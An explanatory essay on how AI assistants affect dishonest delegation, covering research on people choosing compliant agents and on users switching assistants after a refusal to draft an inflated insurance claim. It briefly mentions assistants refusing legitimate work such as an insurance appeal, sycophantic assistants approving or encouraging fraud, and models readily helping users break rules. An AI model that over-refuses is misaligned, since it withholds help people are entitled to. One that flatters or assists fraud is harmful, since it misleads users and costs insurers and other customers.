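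Competition between agents makes this easier. In an invented example, three agents each have $10 to divide for every principal who hires them, and they give the recipient $3, $1 and nothing, respectively. A principal keeps $7 by hiring the first agent and $10 by hiring the third. If agents earn money by attracting clients, the first agent has to give less or lose business. No principal has to ask for a smaller gift, and each agent can claim to be giving clients what they want. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises the experiments as showing that principals tended to choose the agents who would donate the least.

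AI companies may face the same pressure. People who talked to a flattering chatbot said they were more likely to use it again, and a company whose assistant refuses to write false insurance claims may lose some customers to one whose assistant will. But the pressure is probably weaker than in the experiments, because few people choose an assistant to help them commit fraud. Most care more about price, quality and what their employer provides.

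People who delegate don't always want the most selfish result either. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), where agents' decisions affected a third party, principals set targets with ethical limits and offered wages in line with fairness benchmarks. As its title indicates, the study of the collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. But a player who contributes too little in that game may also lose money, whereas a user who inflates an insurance claim passes the cost to others.

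### Choosing a machine by its record

In a supplementary experiment with the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues showed principals how human or machine agents had reported past rolls and asked them to choose one to report for them. Principals preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

When principals wrote their own instructions, by contrast, they did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating. The results may differ because choosing an agent by its record requires no instruction. A user who has heard that an assistant "just does what you ask" can open it, describe the stolen laptop and let it suggest a figure, with less need to ask explicitly for an inflated one.

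Principals may also have preferred the dishonest machine because they expected it to be more reliable. A machine that has always reported sixes will probably do so again, while a person who has always lied might decide to tell the truth. The choice alone therefore can't show whether principals felt less responsible for the machine's false reports.

Cohn and colleagues, whose work is described in the study of the collective risk dilemma, found that people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a human, and that dishonest people preferred the machine. The machine was the other party to the interaction, more like an insurer's automated claims system than the user's assistant. Someone planning to inflate a claim might therefore look for both a compliant assistant and an insurer that handles claims without staff.

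### People who would rather do the task themselves

Many people would rather do a task themselves than delegate it. In the two studies where participants wrote instructions in their own words, Köbis and colleagues also asked them whether they would prefer to use a human, use a machine or do the task themselves in the future. In both, 74 percent put doing the task themselves first.

Honest participants were the most likely to say this, but most of those who had cheated agreed. If cheaters had valued the machine mainly as moral cover, more of them should have wanted to keep it. The result suggests that many people who cheat are willing to do it without the machine, which weakens the idea that a refusal will stop them.

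However, the figure probably overstates how many users would give up their assistants. Delegating saved participants little or no effort, because reporting ten die rolls or one income figure is easy, and those who delegated had to write instructions and trust the agent to follow them. An assistant that drafts a full insurance claim saves much more. When participants in an earlier study could actually choose between reporting for themselves and using a machine, about half delegated. No agent in these studies refused a participant's request, so the participants' answers can't show what people want after a refusal.

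### Who wants a strict AI

People seem to like strict AI systems when the rules bind someone else. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* tested this with companies that had promised to behave ethically. In its first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that used either an AI or one of its executives to check conditions in its factories. They were more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 out of 7) than when the executive did (4.53).

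In another experiment, 299 people read about a bank and again rated the company higher when an AI rather than a human was in charge of compliance (5.24 against 4.21). They also suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36). In a further experiment, some of the 601 participants were told that the checker had previously put profits ahead of ethical rules. This reduced their willingness to buy by a similar amount whether the checker was an AI (about 1.4 points) or a human (about 1.3).

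The preference for AI was less clear when people compared AI and humans directly. In the last experiment, the average rating for checking compliance was near the midpoint of the scale, slightly toward the human side.

None of these participants stood to gain from a lax checker. They were much like an insurer's other customers, who want it to catch false claims because fraud raises their premiums. The user with the stolen laptop may share that view and still look for a more compliant assistant when $500 is at stake. Public support for strict AI therefore doesn't reliably predict whether users will stay with an assistant that refuses them.

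### What is known about switching between assistants

There seem to be no published data on how often users leave an assistant because it refused a request or disagreed with them. Experiments have recorded what people say they would do; for example, participants who received direct refusals said they were less willing to use the chatbot again. But many people who say they would leave a service never do, especially if they pay for it or have years of conversations stored there.

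Some users object strongly to losing an agreeable model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. Many users complained that the new model felt cold, and OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. But the complaints were largely about warmth and personality, and they came from people who cared enough to protest. They don't show how many users left or whether anyone wanted the old model for dishonest purposes.

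Demand for less restricted open-weight models is also hard to interpret. Anyone can download and modify these models, and some people publish versions that refuse less. Some users probably want them for requests that other assistants rightly decline. Others want to write violent fiction, do security research, keep their conversations private or avoid mistaken refusals.

Those mistaken refusals matter here because a user may first switch tools for a good reason. Suppose an assistant refuses to help with a legitimate appeal against an insurer's decision, and the user finds another that helps. The user then has a more compliant tool available the next time they want to do something dishonest. An assistant that refuses too much could therefore weaken the effect of its justified refusals.

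Users who want to switch can find large differences in how readily models comply. In the 2026 tests by Pattison and colleagues, Grok 4 was about eight times as likely as the models overall to help users break fair rules. Those tests covered many kinds of rules, so the gap for insurance claims may be quite different.

Even if every assistant refused most of the time, a persistent user could do well by asking several. Suppose that three assistants each decline 80 percent of false claims, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one complies is:

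1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Companies train real assistants to follow similar rules, so their decisions are probably not independent. If one declines a request, the next is more likely to decline it too, which would lower the user's chance of finding one that complies. But a user who already knows which tool is lax needs to ask only once.

### What happens to 100 refused users

An example with invented numbers illustrates the overall effect of a refusal. An assistant refuses to help 100 users who each want to inflate an insurance claim by $500. If it had complied, the insurer would have lost $50,000. After the refusal, some users drop the idea, some write the false claim by hand, and some switch to another assistant, which complies.

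Suppose also that half of the users would rate their responsibility for the claim at 90 out of 100 and half at 50, and that neither the refusal nor anything they do afterwards changes these ratings. The users who feel less responsible are more likely to switch:

| What users do after the refusal | Users who feel 90 | Users who feel 50 | Total | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the idea | 25 | 5 | 30 | 83 |
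| Write it by hand | 15 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Switch | 10 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

The insurer now pays 70 false claims and loses $35,000, so the refusal has prevented $15,000 of harm. The refusals would look much more effective in the records of the company that runs the first assistant, which would show 100 refusals and no false claims. If only 10 users had dropped the idea, the insurer would have lost $45,000. If the claims stay the same size, the loss depends only on how many people give up, not on whether the rest type the figure themselves or find another tool.

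The size of the claims could also change. If the second assistant is sycophantic, it might encourage users to ask for more. The 20 handwritten claims cost the insurer $10,000, so the loss would be back at $50,000 if each of the 50 switchers inflated their claim by $800 instead of $500:

(20 × $500) + (50 × $800) = $50,000

In that case, the refusal would have prevented nothing, even though 30 people had become honest because of it.

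Now suppose the first company surveys the 50 users who did not switch. Their average rating is 82, compared with 70 for all 100 users before the refusal. The average is higher because most of the users who felt least responsible have left, while nobody's feelings have changed. But the company might conclude that its refusals make people feel more responsible.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of sorting happens. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* describes an experiment by Gino, Krupka and Weber in which people cheated more when they could choose whether to have the opportunity to cheat than when everyone had it. This result calls for some caution because Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. In a separate experiment by Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan, winner-take-all payment schemes seemed to attract more dishonest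 people.

Sorting can also affect the group that acts by hand. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could either divide money themselves or leave the decision to an agent. Those who chose to divide it themselves gave recipients less than the agents did. People who write a false claim after a refusal may likewise be unusually determined to get the money. If they report feeling very responsible, that may be because they were always willing to accept responsibility for a selfish choice, rather than because typing the figure changed how they felt.

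To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign users to refusal or compliance and track everyone, including those who leave.

### Whether switching makes the choice feel more like one's own

Looking for a second assistant could make users feel more responsible. The first request may have been careless, perhaps a vague instruction to make the claim as strong as possible. After the assistant refuses and explains the problem, the user knows what is wrong with the claim and has to decide again. Someone who then opens another tool to get the false figure has chosen deliberately, and will find it hard to believe that the idea came from the machine.

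Observers would probably hold users more responsible for a choice if those users turned to a more compliant tool after an AI advised against it. In the punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues, judges held people more responsible for selfish choices made against an AI's advice. Users may judge themselves more leniently.

The second assistant could also make the user feel less responsible, particularly if it approves of the plan. The user has two opinions and can decide that the first assistant was too cautious. If one tool objects and another says that everyone rounds up, a plain lie can start to look like something reasonable people disagree about. The approval is also the last opinion the user gets before sending the claim.

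Some users may look for approval on purpose. The overview of selection effects also mentions a study in which people who were more willing to cheat were more likely to choose information that helped them justify cheating. Similarly, a user might try one assistant after another until one provides a good excuse. Finding the excuse this way would take more effort than getting it on the first try, but the user might find it just as comforting.

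Which effect is larger probably depends on what the second assistant does. If it writes the claim without comment, it gives the user no new reason to think the claim is acceptable and leaves the first assistant's objection unanswered. Commanders in the shock experiments by Caspar and colleagues felt nearly as responsible as people who acted alone, so silent compliance may not make users feel much less responsible. A tool that also praises the plan seems more likely to have that effect. This is a guess from related evidence, since no experiment has compared silent compliance with praise after a refusal.

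The reason for switching also matters. Someone who switches because the first assistant was slow or misunderstood the request has not made a second moral choice, and may barely remember the refusal by the time they send the claim. Researchers who want to know whether switching makes users feel more responsible would have to ask them why they switched.

### Remedies that apply to every tool

AI companies could agree on shared standards for requests such as writing false insurance claims. If the main assistants all declined these requests, users would have to search longer for help, and more of them might give up. No company would lose customers to a direct rival by refusing. The standards could also cover pushback, for instance by having each assistant ask what the user paid before writing a claim.

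A company that doesn't adopt a shared standard could attract the customers whom other companies turn away, much as the least generous agents attracted principals. Companies also can't enforce a standard on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. And a badly drafted standard might spread the same mistaken refusals to every assistant, leaving users with a legitimate request no alternative.

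Holding the user legally liable avoids the problem of switching tools, because a false claim is fraud whichever tool wrote it. Most people would also hold the user responsible, at least when the user supplied the figure. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and that evidence could include a record of the first assistant's refusal.

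However, liability may deter users only through fear of getting caught, without making them feel responsible. Making such records easier to obtain would also expose honest users' private conversations and give dishonest users a reason to switch to a tool that keeps no records.

Governments can also take action against companies that sell tools for deception. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission approved a final order against Rytr, the writing tool that had produced false reviews from vague instructions. The commission set the order aside a year later, so this approach is uncertain even for a tool with obvious potential for abuse. Holding companies liable might also let users feel that a false claim was the company's fault.

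The insurer can do more than any assistant to return the decision to the user, because it receives every claim. It could require users to type the price themselves and confirm a statement such as "I paid this amount for the laptop". Users who had switched assistants would still have to state the lie in their own name. Asking for a receipt would stop many false claims, but it would leave users with no choice to feel responsible for.

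This fits two of the recommendations from Köbis and colleagues. They suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default, and avoiding systems that make it easy to claim ignorance of what a machine will do. The wording of the statement probably matters. Köbis and colleagues cite a study of more than 21,000 people by Zickfeld and colleagues, which found that the effect of honesty oaths depends on their content, and infer from it that specific statements should work better than general ones.

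A typed statement would not stop a determined user, and an AI agent that can fill in web forms could also type the price and tick the box. The insurer would then need to check that the user had personally confirmed the figure, perhaps with a short phone call. A call would cost more than a web form, but it would let the insurer ask every user "What did you pay for it?", including those whose assistant never asked.
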